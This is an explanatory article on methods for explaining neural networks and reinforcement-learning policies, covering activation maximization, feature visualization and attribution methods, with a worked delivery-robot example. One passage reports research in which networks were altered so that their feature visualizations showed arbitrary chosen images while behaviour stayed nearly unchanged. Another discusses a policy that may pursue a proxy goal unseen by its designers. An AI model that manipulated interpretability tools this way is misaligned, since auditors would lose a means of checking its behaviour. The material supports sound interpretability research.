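# Methods for eliciting the intent of deep neural networks and of learned policies

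## What does it mean to ask a neural network for its intent?

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Some networks classify inputs, for example by labelling a photograph "boat" or "horse". Others control something, such as a game character, a robot or a cooling plant. A network used this way is a policy, a function that maps what an agent observes to its choice of action. Anyone with access to a network can inspect its numbers, but they explain very little about why it chose one class or action over another. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining such choices after the fact, and some describe their aim as eliciting the network's "intent".

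"Intent" can mean the evidence an action rests on, the outcome the agent expects from the action, or the goal the agent pursues across many situations. Researchers designed many of the methods for classifiers, which take no actions, so it is unclear which of these kinds of intent the methods can elicit. Answering that first requires some background on how networks compute and how a policy is learned.

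### How a network computes

A network consists of simple arithmetic units, the neurons, in a sequence of layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the total. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, a tutorial on explaining network decisions, write this as

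$$a_k = \sigma\Big(\sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ (its output for a given input), $w_{jk}$ is the weight on the connection from neuron $j$, and $b_k$ is the bias. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Without some nonlinearity, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, and that neuron's raw score is the logit of the class. A final step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

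The tutorial contains a small network that returns the larger of two non-negative numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Three hidden neurons compute $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, $h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ and $h_3 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, and the output neuron computes $f = \max(0,\ 0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2 + 0.5h_3)$. For the input (3, 1), the hidden activations are 2, 0 and 4, so the output is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

The gradient of $f$ is a list of slopes, one per input, each giving the rate at which the output changes when that input rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all of them in one sweep from the output back to the input, using the chain rule. In the example, the output rises by 0.5 for each unit of increase in any hidden neuron. The neuron $h_1$ has a slope of 1 with respect to $x_1$ and −1 with respect to $x_2$. The neuron $h_2$ stays at zero when either input changes slightly,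 so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The neuron $h_3$ has a slope of 1 with respect to both inputs. Multiplying the slopes along each path and adding the results gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for $x_1$ and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for $x_2$. This is correct because the output is the larger input, which does not change when the smaller one changes slightly. At the input (1, 3) the two slopes are swapped. A gradient describes the function only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input where it is computed.

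Training uses the same sweep to compute slopes with respect to the weights. The slope of the output with respect to the weight on $h_1$ is the activation of $h_1$, which is 2. If the output of 3 were too high, training would lower that weight a little and move on to the next example. Many explanation methods keep the weights fixed and compute slopes with respect to the input instead.

### How a policy comes about

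In reinforcement learning, an agent uses rewards to improve its behaviour. At each step it takes an action in its current state, moves to a new state and receives a numerical reward. The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states and actions, the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the reward $r(s, a)$. It usually includes a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy, $\pi$, either picks one action for each state or assigns probabilities to the actions.

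Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines the two quantities that most algorithms estimate. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the total future reward to expect from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total to expect from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{t+1} \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

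A delivery robot stands at a junction in an office building with a parcel for room 12. If it turns left, it arrives on its third move, counting the turn itself. If it turns right, it arrives on its fifth. The robot gets a reward of 10 for arriving with the parcel and nothing for any other move, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The Q-value is then 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 for turning left and 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56, for turning right. A robot that picks the action with the highest Q-value turns left.

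The robot has to learn these numbers, and Q-learning is one way of doing so. After each move it shifts the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next move:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. Suppose the estimate for turning left starts at 0, the best move in the next state already has its correct value of 9, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first visit raises the estimate to 0.5 × (0.9 × 9) = 4.05, the second to 6.075, and later visits bring it close to 8.1.

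A table of Q-values works for a building with a few dozen positions, but a robot with a camera sees too many different images for a table, so a neural network replaces it. The Deep Q-Network, for example, approximates the Q-function with a network, while other algorithms train a policy and a value function together. In both cases, the network takes an image and outputs a score for each action, so it looks much like a classifier with "left" and "right" as its classes.

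The comparison between agents and classifiers has limits. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021), a survey that also proposes a framework for explaining agents, points out that a classifier handles each input on its own, whereas an agent's present state depends largely on its earlier actions. A classifier also learns to give the right answer, while an agent learns to collect reward. No label in the training data marks "left" as the correct response to the view from the junction, and the turn is good because of what follows it.

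### Where the phrase comes from

Talk of eliciting intent goes back to a short passage in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, then at Google Brain and DeepMind, wanted to know why reinforcement learning had done so well in simulation but made so little progress in real systems. They list nine obstacles, including the need to learn from fixed logs or very few trials, safety constraints that the agent must almost never violate, reward functions that nobody has fully specified, and delays in sensors and actuators. The seventh is that system operators want explainable policies and actions.

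Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue for explainability because the humans who own and operate real systems want reassurance about a controller's intentions and some insight into its failures. They think this matters most when a policy finds an unexpected way of controlling a system, because the owners will want to understand its "longer-term intent" before they accept it. When a policy makes an error, somebody also has to be able to trace the origin.

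The passage then points to three lines of existing work. The first turns a trained network into a program that people can read. The second consists of methods "to attempt to elicit the intent of deep neural networks". The passage cites the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues for these methods and suggests that they "could also be used to understand a learned policy". The third relies on agents that plan with a model of their environment. Their simulated futures, or rollouts, may show what the policy was trying to achieve. The passage puts quotation marks around the word "intent" only when it discusses this third line.

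The paper holds that an explanation is good to the extent that it helps a human understand the policy's intent, and it proposes measuring this in experiments with paid online participants. Its table of metrics gives formulas for safety violations and robustness, but lists only "User Evals" for explainability. The passage points to other literature in a few sentences and reports no trial of any of the three approaches on a policy, so it is weak evidence that the methods work on agents.

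A follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), ran experiments on eight of the nine obstacles and left out explainability because evaluating it objectively "is not trivial". It repeats the worry about longer-term intent almost word for word, but instead of citing the tutorial, it recommends symbolic languages for planning and "options", which are well-defined sub-skills that a controller combines to solve a task. These suggestions fit the worry better than a picture showing which pixels mattered at one moment, because a sub-skill such as "go to the lift" describes a stretch of future behaviour.

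### What the tutorial sets out to do

Montavon, Samek and Müller restrict their tutorial in two ways. They cover only post-hoc methods, which take a trained network as given, and leave out networks designed to be interpretable. They also aim only for what they call a functional understanding, which means characterising how the network's outputs relate to its inputs without trying to work out its internal mechanism or what its internal representations stand for. This second restriction applies more to the methods' results than to their procedures. Several of the methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, which is the subject of the tutorial's second half, pass a signal backwards through every layer, but the result is a statement about the input.

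The tutorial is organised around definitions of interpretation and explanation. An interpretation translates an abstract concept, such as a class the network has learned, into a domain that people can understand. Images and text are such domains, but abstract vector spaces and lists of undocumented input features are not. An explanation is the collection of features in the interpretable domain that contributed to the network's decision on a single example. In practice it is a list of scores, one per input feature, with positive scores for relevant features and zero for irrelevant ones. For a photograph that the network classifies as "boat", the explanation might be a heatmap in which the pixels of the boats light up and most of the background stays dark.

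Some of the applications check a trained classifier. In one, a heatmap showed that an image classifier recognised horses largely by a copyright tag that appeared on many horse pictures. The others use a network to study scientific questions: which parts of a molecule account for its electronic properties, which brain regions indicate that a person is imagining a movement of the right hand, and which letters of a DNA sequence matter for protein binding. Self-driving cars appear only in the introduction, as a field in which reliance on the correct features must be guaranteed. None of the worked examples involves an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

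The methods can be applied to a learned policy because they need only a function $f(x)$ with an input that people can inspect, and $f$ can be the logit or Q-value of an action as well as the logit of a class. To this extent, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues were right that the methods carry over. For the delivery robot, an interpretation would be a synthetic camera image that maximizes the logit or Q-value of a left turn, and an explanation would be a heatmap over the image the robot actually received at the junction. Neither describes anything that happens after the turn.

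Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that the methods then available for explaining agents, borrowed from classifiers, highlight what in the current environment drives an action but leave out what the agent expects the action to achieve. They add that the notion of intent "makes little sense" for a supervised classifier. The framework in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* goes further and classes explanations that run from perception to action as zero-order, a purely reactive level with no intentionality.

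One can defend the 2019 suggestion against both. The operators in that paper want insight into failures and reassurance about the robot's longer-term intent. If the robot keeps turning left at the wrong junctions and a heatmap shows that the choice depends on a poster, the operators have learned something they can act on, as the owners of the horse classifier did. But a heatmap seems ill-suited to reassuring them about longer-term intent.

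### Evidence, expected outcome and goal

The disagreement is easier to state if we separate three meanings of "intent" that appear in the works above, although none of them divides the word in exactly this way. The evidence for an action is the part of the input on which the choice depends. The expected outcome is the set of future states that the choice presupposes. The goal is what the agent keeps pursuing when circumstances change.

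The delivery robot shows how these can differ, though they all seem to agree on an ordinary working day. Suppose the robot turns left at the junction, where its camera picks up a sign for rooms 10 to 14 and a blue poster next to it. Beyond the turn, a ramp and a lift both lead to room 12 and are equally fast. Room 12 also contains the robot's charging dock.

Two otherwise identical robots could make this turn on different evidence, one relying on the sign and the other on the poster. The difference would show when someone took the poster down. A heatmap is the natural tool for finding it earlier, provided the heatmap is accurate.

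Two other robots could rely on the same sign and have the same errand, but one would then take the ramp and the other the lift. Both assign 8.1 to turning left, because both routes deliver the parcel on the third move, so neither the action nor its Q-value distinguishes them. A heatmap of the junction image might well be identical for the two. An operator who knows that the lift is out of service would want to know which route the robot will take.

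An expected outcome also includes effects the agent is not trying to bring about. Suppose the corridor lights come on whenever something passes on the left. The robot's turn causes this, and a robot with a good model of the building would predict it, but it would be odd to call it the purpose of the turn. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test for such cases. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under an alternative action would make the alternative just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, a robot surgeon operates to save a patient, but the surgery kills him. A guarantee that the patient would also die without surgery would not make withholding it equally good, so the surgeon did not intend the death. At the junction, a guarantee that turning right would switch on the same lights leaves the right turn at 6.56, against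 8.1 for the left turn, so the lights fail the test. Delivery passes, because a guarantee that turning right would also deliver the parcel on the third move makes the two turns equally good.

By the same reasoning, intermediate steps that help towards the final result also count as intended. A robot that heads for the lift intends, on this occasion, to reach the lift. But if the doors were stuck, it would presumably give up on the lift and take the ramp to room 12. A goal, as meant here, is what the robot would still pursue after such a change. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, repeats an example from the psychologist Lombrozo. If a wall stands between Romeo and Juliet, he will climb it or knock it down, whereas iron filings on their way to a magnet stop at the obstacle. Watching Romeo cross an open square would not show this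 difference, because nothing blocks his way.

People tend to want this last kind of information. Yau and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Malle that around 70 per cent of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intent. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) argues that people usually ask about end goals, desires or rewards rather than the features relevant to a single action. It follows an older tradition in which an intention, unlike a belief or a desire, has as its content a state of affairs that the agent aims at and has committed itself to. It is debatable how much of that vocabulary fits a neural network. A goal in the weaker sense above requires only a pattern in what the agent does when something gets in its way, not a psychological commitment.

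Existing ways of grouping the methods don't follow these distinctions. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and finds that researchers have no agreed taxonomy. He groups methods by whether they explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of steps, or a single action, but an explanation of a single action can still concern either its evidence or its expected outcome. The *Broad-XAI* framework comes closest to the distinctions made here. It adapts a psychological model of how people account for behaviour, and has separate categories for perception, goal, action and outcome. It adds a category for dispositions, meaning temporary internal motivations such as a safety threshold being passed, and another for the wider expectations that an agent has to meet.

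That framework also contains an argument for leaving goals out of most explanations. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent has one preset goal, which needs no explanation because the user already knows it or can learn it by watching the agent over time. This is reasonable as long as the policy has learned to pursue what the designers rewarded, but the delivery robot may not have. Throughout its training, every trip that ended with a parcel in room 12 also ended at the charging dock, so a policy that steers towards the dock would have collected the same rewards as one that steers towards the recipient. Its designers would describe its goal as delivery, and watching it in that building would seem to confirm this. The two policies would behave differently only once somebody moved the dock to another room.

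## What input does a network respond to most strongly?

Moving the dock would reveal which goal the robot had learned, but somebody would first have to suspect that the dock mattered. One way to find features that might matter is to search for the input that a network scores highest and look at what it contains. Researchers call this search activation maximization and the resulting pictures feature visualizations. The 2019 survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* credits Erhan, Bengio and colleagues with introducing the problem under the name activation maximization.

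### Climbing the gradient

The procedure keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. One chooses an output, such as the logit of "left", and starts from an image of random noise. Backpropagation gives the slope of the output with respect to every pixel, and each pixel then moves a little in the direction that raises the output. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the step as

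$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. Repeating the step leads uphill, but usually only to a local peak, so a different starting image can give a different result.

The small network that returns the larger of two numbers shows why the basic procedure fails. At the input (3, 1) the slopes are 1 and 0, so the search increases the first number forever. Subtracting a penalty of $0.1(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ from the output solves this. The slopes at (3, 1) become 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, a step of size 1 leads to (3.4, 0.8), and further steps approach (5, 0). The 5 comes from the penalty, and halving the penalty would make it 10. A search that starts from (1, 3) approaches (0, 5) instead.

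### Three objectives

Montavon and colleagues call the input that such a search finds a prototype, and they give three objectives for finding one. The simplest uses the same kind of penalty:

$$\max_x\ \log p(\omega_c \mid x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$$

Here $p(\omega_c \mid x)$ is the probability the network assigns to class $\omega_c$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On photographs this gives mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour. These images produce a strong response but often look unnatural.

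To get more plausible inputs, one can replace the penalty with a model of the data, which the tutorial calls an expert. The expert estimates the density $p(x)$, that is, how probable an input is among real ones:

$$\max_x\ \log p(\omega_c \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(\omega_c \mid x)\,p(x)$ equals $p(x \mid \omega_c)\,p(\omega_c)$, and the last factor does not depend on $x$. If both models are accurate, the prototype is therefore the most probable input for the class.

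Densities of complex images are hard to learn. The remaining objective avoids them with a generative model, a network $g$ that turns a short list of numbers, the code $z$, into an image:

$$\max_z\ \log p(\omega_c \mid g(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert^2$$

The search now maximizes the network's response over the space of codes, and the penalty favours codes that the generator would often draw. The tutorial points out that probable codes do not always produce probable images.

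Montavon and colleagues compared the approaches on handwritten digits, using a three-layer classifier. For the simple penalty, they measured distance from the digit's average image instead of from zero, and for the generator, they measured distance from the average code. The classifier assigned every prototype to its class with full certainty, but only the density model and the generator produced sharp, realistic digits. A network's confidence in an image is therefore a poor guide to whether the image resembles the inputs the network will receive.

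### How closely should the data model fit?

The tutorial distinguishes four cases. If the data model is absent or very coarse, the search maximizes only the class probability and may end far from any real input. If the data model is overfitted, the search in effect maximizes the data model, and the network under study has little effect on the resulting image. The two cases in between are a slightly loose model, such as one that only favours natural colours, and a model that follows the data more closely.

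How closely the data model should fit its training data depends on the purpose. Someone who trusts the network and wants to learn about a concept from it should avoid a loose model, because the prototype may not represent the concept. Someone checking the network for faults should avoid an overfitted model, because it can hide them. For example, the delivery robot might rely on the blue poster, while the data model has learned from images in which the poster always hangs next to the room sign. A tightly fitted model will give almost no density to a poster without a sign, so the prototype for "left" will contain both, and the robot will seem to be reading the sign. A looser model might allow a prototype that shows mostly the blue poster.

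A single prototype also cannot represent a concept that takes several forms. The larger-number network had two equally good answers, (5, 0) and (0, 5), and their average would represent neither. Montavon and colleagues note that class probabilities may have several peaks, or one long ridge, and cite work that interprets an image class through several local prototypes. Another option is to keep the search close to a chosen reference input, but the tighter this constraint, the more the prototype resembles the reference, until it adds no new information. It then makes more sense to ask which features of the reference input mattered, which is the subject of attribution.

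### Can the pictures be trusted?

*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that, without constraints, the search often produces fine-grained artifacts like those in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network err. Most practical methods therefore combine several constraints that need little computation. *SALVE* (2025) penalizes large pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and randomly transforms the image before each step so that the result does not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. MACO, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents as relying on minimal assumptions, fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its level in a typical image and lets the search change only the phases.

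These constraints can work too well. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) fed the finished pictures back to the network that had produced them and counted how often it recognised the intended class. They repeated the test with CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text. The figures below are for ResNet50, a common image classifier. "Fourier" is a standard baseline that optimises frequencies instead of pixels, and DeepInversion is a method that uses feature statistics.

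| Source of the pictures | Recognised by ResNet50 itself | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1% |

Surprisingly, a network can misclassify most of the pictures optimized for its own classes. Görgün and colleagues think that irrelevant features in the pictures cause these errors. Their method matches the distribution of activations inside the network to the distribution that real reference images produce, rather than maximizing an output. In a study with 58 participants, people found these pictures easier to interpret. But the reference images for a class are photographs of that class, so the pictures may be recognisable partly because of features that come from the photographs and that the network doesn't rely on.

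Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes pictures generated to maximize its response the same way it processes photographs. They generated pictures for the output classes of Inception-V1, an older image classifier, and compared the activations in each layer. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The generated pictures scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and rose only in the last third. A picture generated for "cat" can thus raise the cat logit through different intermediate activations than photographs of cats produce. The test covered one visualization method on one network, but it can be repeated on others.

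Geirhos and colleagues also modified networks so that the visualizations showed whatever the researchers chose, while behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same. In one case accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Such tampering requires access to the network, and the researchers don't know whether it will become realistic, but the possibility is a reason for an outside auditor not to rely on the visualizations.

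Geirhos and colleagues also prove a result that applies to untampered networks. Suppose an observer knows the inputs at which a function reaches its maximum and minimum, and its values there. Guessing the halfway value for every other input is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no use of those two inputs can guarantee a better prediction across all inputs, because every network has a counterpart with the same extremes that behaves very differently elsewhere. For example, two robots could share the same best image for "left" while one also scores nearly every other corridor view highly and the other scores them all near zero. The theorem does not show how often trained networks with the same best image differ this much. Geirhos and colleagues still consider the pictures useful for exploration alongside real examples, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

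There is a further problem with looking for a single best input. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the peak of a distribution over images can be very unlike a typical image. A standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions, for example, is densest at the origin, but almost all its samples lie about 100 units away. Zhou and colleagues therefore draw many images from a reweighted distribution,

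$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the activation of the feature under study and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours it. Four human raters, who did not know which method had produced which images, scored sets for 100 features on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. The ratings measure how clear the pictures are, and Zhou and colleagues concede that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) has a similar worry that its own constraints may sometimes be too restrictive and conceal genuine structure.

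Tests with human participants can also mislead. In a common design, participants see example images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) points out that people can sometimes choose correctly by grouping similar objects, without being able to say what the unit detects. Its control experiment replaces the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones. If the test measured only understanding of the unit, participants shown the uninformative examples should do no better than chance.

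### From classifiers to agents

The same search works in principle on an agent's Q-values or logits. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) released trained game-playing agents. It applied a standard visualization library to their output neurons, found that this "sometimes yields interpretable features", and suggested that a generative model of game frames might help.

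Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal built such a model in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019). They first tried ordinary activation maximization with the usual penalties, blurring and random transformations, but the resulting images were far from any valid game state. They think this happened because the agents' visual features are too simple to reconstruct a typical frame.

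Rupprecht and colleagues' generator is a variant of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and reconstructs it. It learns from 10,000 frames collected while the agent plays, occasionally taking a random action. Small details such as the ball in *Pong* matter greatly to an agent but hardly affect the average error over all pixels. They therefore weight the reconstruction error by a saliency map of the agent and penalize any difference between the agent's outputs on the real and reconstructed frames. The search then adjusts the code to optimize a chosen target, with a penalty for codes the generator would rarely draw.

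The targets include the Q-value of one action, such as braking. Others look for states where even the best action has a low value, where even the worst has a high value, or where the gap between best and worst is large. Another pair raises or lowers the sum of all Q-values. For the value of the best action they use a smooth approximation,

$$T^-(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

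which is an average of the Q-values $q_i$ that gives more weight to higher ones. For the delivery robot's 8.1 and 6.56, with $\beta = 1$, it comes to about 7.83, and it approaches 8.1 as $\beta$ grows.

As a test of the generator, agents played while seeing only its reconstructed frames. In *Pong*, the agent kept its full score of 14, but with frames from an ordinary variational autoencoder its score fell to −8. In *Q\*bert*, the score dropped from 64 to 31 with the generator's frames, so the reconstructions still lacked something the agent needed.

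The method exposed a weakness in an agent trained to play *Seaquest*, a game in which a submarine must surface for air. When Rupprecht and colleagues maximized the Q-value of each action in turn, many of the pictures showed a nearly empty oxygen meter, whichever action they had chosen. Only moving up makes sense when oxygen is that low, so they suspected that the agent had not learned to surface. They then watched it play and found that it died mainly from suffocation, not from collisions with enemies.

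Rupprecht and colleagues also trained agents in a driving simulator. States that maximized the value of braking tended to contain cars and people, but one showed an empty road, which suggested that the agent braked unnecessarily. Another agent learned to drive among pedestrians who crossed carefully. The states from which it expected little reward contained traffic lights and other cars, but never an imminent collision with a person. They concluded that the agent did not recognise the danger to pedestrians. When they moved the agent to a simulation where people crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

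The driving test confirmed the suspicion about the agent's behaviour, but the pictures alone were weaker evidence. The generator was a tight data model learned from frames in which pedestrians kept out of the way, so it may have been unable to draw a near-collision even if the agent would have scored one very low. Although 73 per cent of the generated driving states differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels, that doesn't show that the generator could produce a near-collision. Rupprecht and colleagues don't report how often the method leads to false suspicions.

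Generative models can also start from a state the agent has encountered. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) alters a frame from a game such as *Space Invaders* so that the outcome is different, to explain why the agent did not act differently.

### What a preferred state says about intent

A prototype for an action mainly helps identify the evidence used to choose that action. If the prototype image for "left" is mostly blue, the blue poster probably influences the choice, but the image cannot establish whether the poster did so on a particular trip. The image also doesn't reveal the expected outcome, because it shows nothing that happens after the turn.

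Maximizing a value function looks like a more promising way to find a goal, since the value should be high close to whatever earns reward. For example, the robot's value is 10 at the door of room 12, one move from delivery. But a high value means only that the agent can expect a lot of reward from that state onwards, for whatever reason. In the game *Kung Fu Master*, one of the high-value states that Rupprecht and colleagues found was an easy one with many points available. An agent may be unable to bring about such a state, because the game controls where the opponents appear. The search can also return an image that no sequence of actions would produce, and the value estimate for such an image may be wrong.

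Some agents are trained with a separate policy and value function but choose their actions from the policy alone. The states that the value function rates highly may therefore not be the ones the policy steers toward.

For the robot with the charging dock, the highest-value images would presumably show the door of room 12 with the dock behind it, because the two always appeared together in training. A generator trained on those trips would be unlikely to separate them. A less constrained generator might produce an image of a dock in an unfamiliar room. If that image had a high value, the operators would have good reason to move the real dock and watch where the robot goes.

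## Which inputs did a decision rest on?

Even if the robot's best image for "left" is mostly blue, the poster may have played no part in the robot's turn this morning. To find out, researchers take the camera image from that trip and score each pixel by how much it mattered to the output. They call these scores an attribution, and the scores laid over the image a saliency map. Different scoring formulas can give very different results for the same network and image, even when every calculation is correct.

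Part of the reason is that people ask two different questions. For a network that detects cars, Montavon and colleagues distinguish between asking what makes an image more or less a car and asking what makes it a car. A network can react strongly to changes in pixels that currently contribute nothing to its output. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a photograph of a scooter on an empty street. The street is not evidence of a scooter, but the output is sensitive to those pixels because replacing them with motorbike-like shapes would raise the score.

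We can compare the formulas by hand on the small network that returns the larger of two non-negative numbers. Suppose the robot's network first reduces the junction image to two numbers, $x_1$ for how clearly the room sign shows and $x_2$ for how clearly the poster shows. It then uses the larger number as the logit of "left", so either cue can support the turn without the other. On this trip, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$. The hidden activations are $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = 5$, and the output is 0.5 + 0 + 2.5 = 3.

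### What would change the output

Sensitivity analysis scores each input by the square of its slope:

$$R_i = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

At (3, 2), as at (3, 1), the slope is 1 for the larger input and 0 for the smaller, so the squares are 1 for the sign and 0 for the poster. Making the sign slightly clearer would raise the logit, but doing the same to the poster would not change it.

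These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which is 1 here, not to the output, which is 3. They also ignore how much of a feature is present. In a linear classifier, which computes $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the sensitivity of input $i$ is $w_i^2$ for every image, even one without the feature. Squaring also hides the direction of the effect, so an input that lowers the output gets the same score as one that raises it equally fast.

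A larger change is often more informative than a tiny one. The removal method replaces one input at a time with a baseline value $x_i'$, which stands for the feature being absent, and records how far the output falls:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x_1, \dots, x_i', \dots, x_d)$$

With zero as the baseline, removing the sign leaves (0, 2), and the output falls from 3 to 2. Removing the poster leaves (3, 0), and the output stays at 3, so the scores are again (1, 0). Removing both cues would lower the output by 3, but the two scores add up to only 1, because the poster still produces a logit of 2 without the sign.

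For images, one usually covers a patch of pixels at a time, which is called occlusion. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review of explanation methods, that this requires only the network's outputs, so it works even on a network that runs on someone else's server. But the robot has never seen a grey square over the poster, and the output could drop for that reason alone. One remedy is to fill the gap with plausible wall, although the result then depends on the model that generates the wall.

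### What makes up the output

A decomposition divides the output itself among the inputs, so that the scores add up to $f(x)$. But Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that the scores would still add up, with none negative, if one spread the output evenly over all pixels or assigned all of it to the first. For the robot, (1.5, 1.5) and (3, 0) both meet these conditions. A method therefore needs a further reason to choose one division over another.

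One possible reason comes from the Taylor expansion, which describes a function near a chosen point by its value there plus slope times distance:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x = \tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \varepsilon$$

The point $\tilde{x}$ is a root point, chosen so that $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$. Each term of the sum is then the relevance of one input, and $\varepsilon$ is the error of the linear approximation. For a photograph of a building among trees, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees unchanged. The search for a root point can be slow or fail, and it may return an adversarial example that looks identical to the original. The explanation then consists of differences that nobody can see.

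ReLU networks without biases avoid this search. Doubling all inputs of such a network doubles its output, and shrinking the inputs towards zero shrinks the output in proportion without changing any slope. A root point can therefore lie next to the zero input, in the same direction as $x$, and the relevance becomes the gradient times the input:

$$R_i = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The larger-number network has no biases, so this applies. The scores are 3 × 1 = 3 for the sign and 2 × 0 = 0 for the poster, and they add up to the output of 3.

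With biases, the gradient at the input can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider the one-input network $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ its output rises from 0 to 1, and from there on it is flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives zero, although the input is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slopes along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

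$$R_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

In the one-input example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero over the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1, which matches the change in the output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

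For the robot, the path from (0, 0) to (3, 2) runs through the points $(3t, 2t)$. The sign is the stronger cue all along the path, so the slopes are 1 and 0 throughout and the scores are (3, 0). Gradient times input gives the same scores. Samek and colleagues prove in the 2020 review that the two methods agree for any ReLU network without biases when the path starts from zero. Larger networks need an approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points along the path are usually enough, and recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the right total.

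Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs. Let $P$ be the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ the network's output when only the inputs in the subset $S$ are present and the others are at their baseline. The score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P| - 1 - |S|)!}{|P|!}\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

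The fraction weights each subset so that the result equals an average over every order in which the inputs could be added. Adding the sign first raises the output from 0 to 3, and adding the poster then changes nothing. Adding the poster first raises the output from 0 to 2, and adding the sign then raises it by 1. The sign's average contribution is therefore (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, and the poster's is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1.

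The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of inputs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and following even one order to its end takes 10,000 runs of the network. Practical versions such as Kernel SHAP run the network on a sample of the subsets and fit a linear model to the results. Many subsets produce images unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that this could distort the scores.

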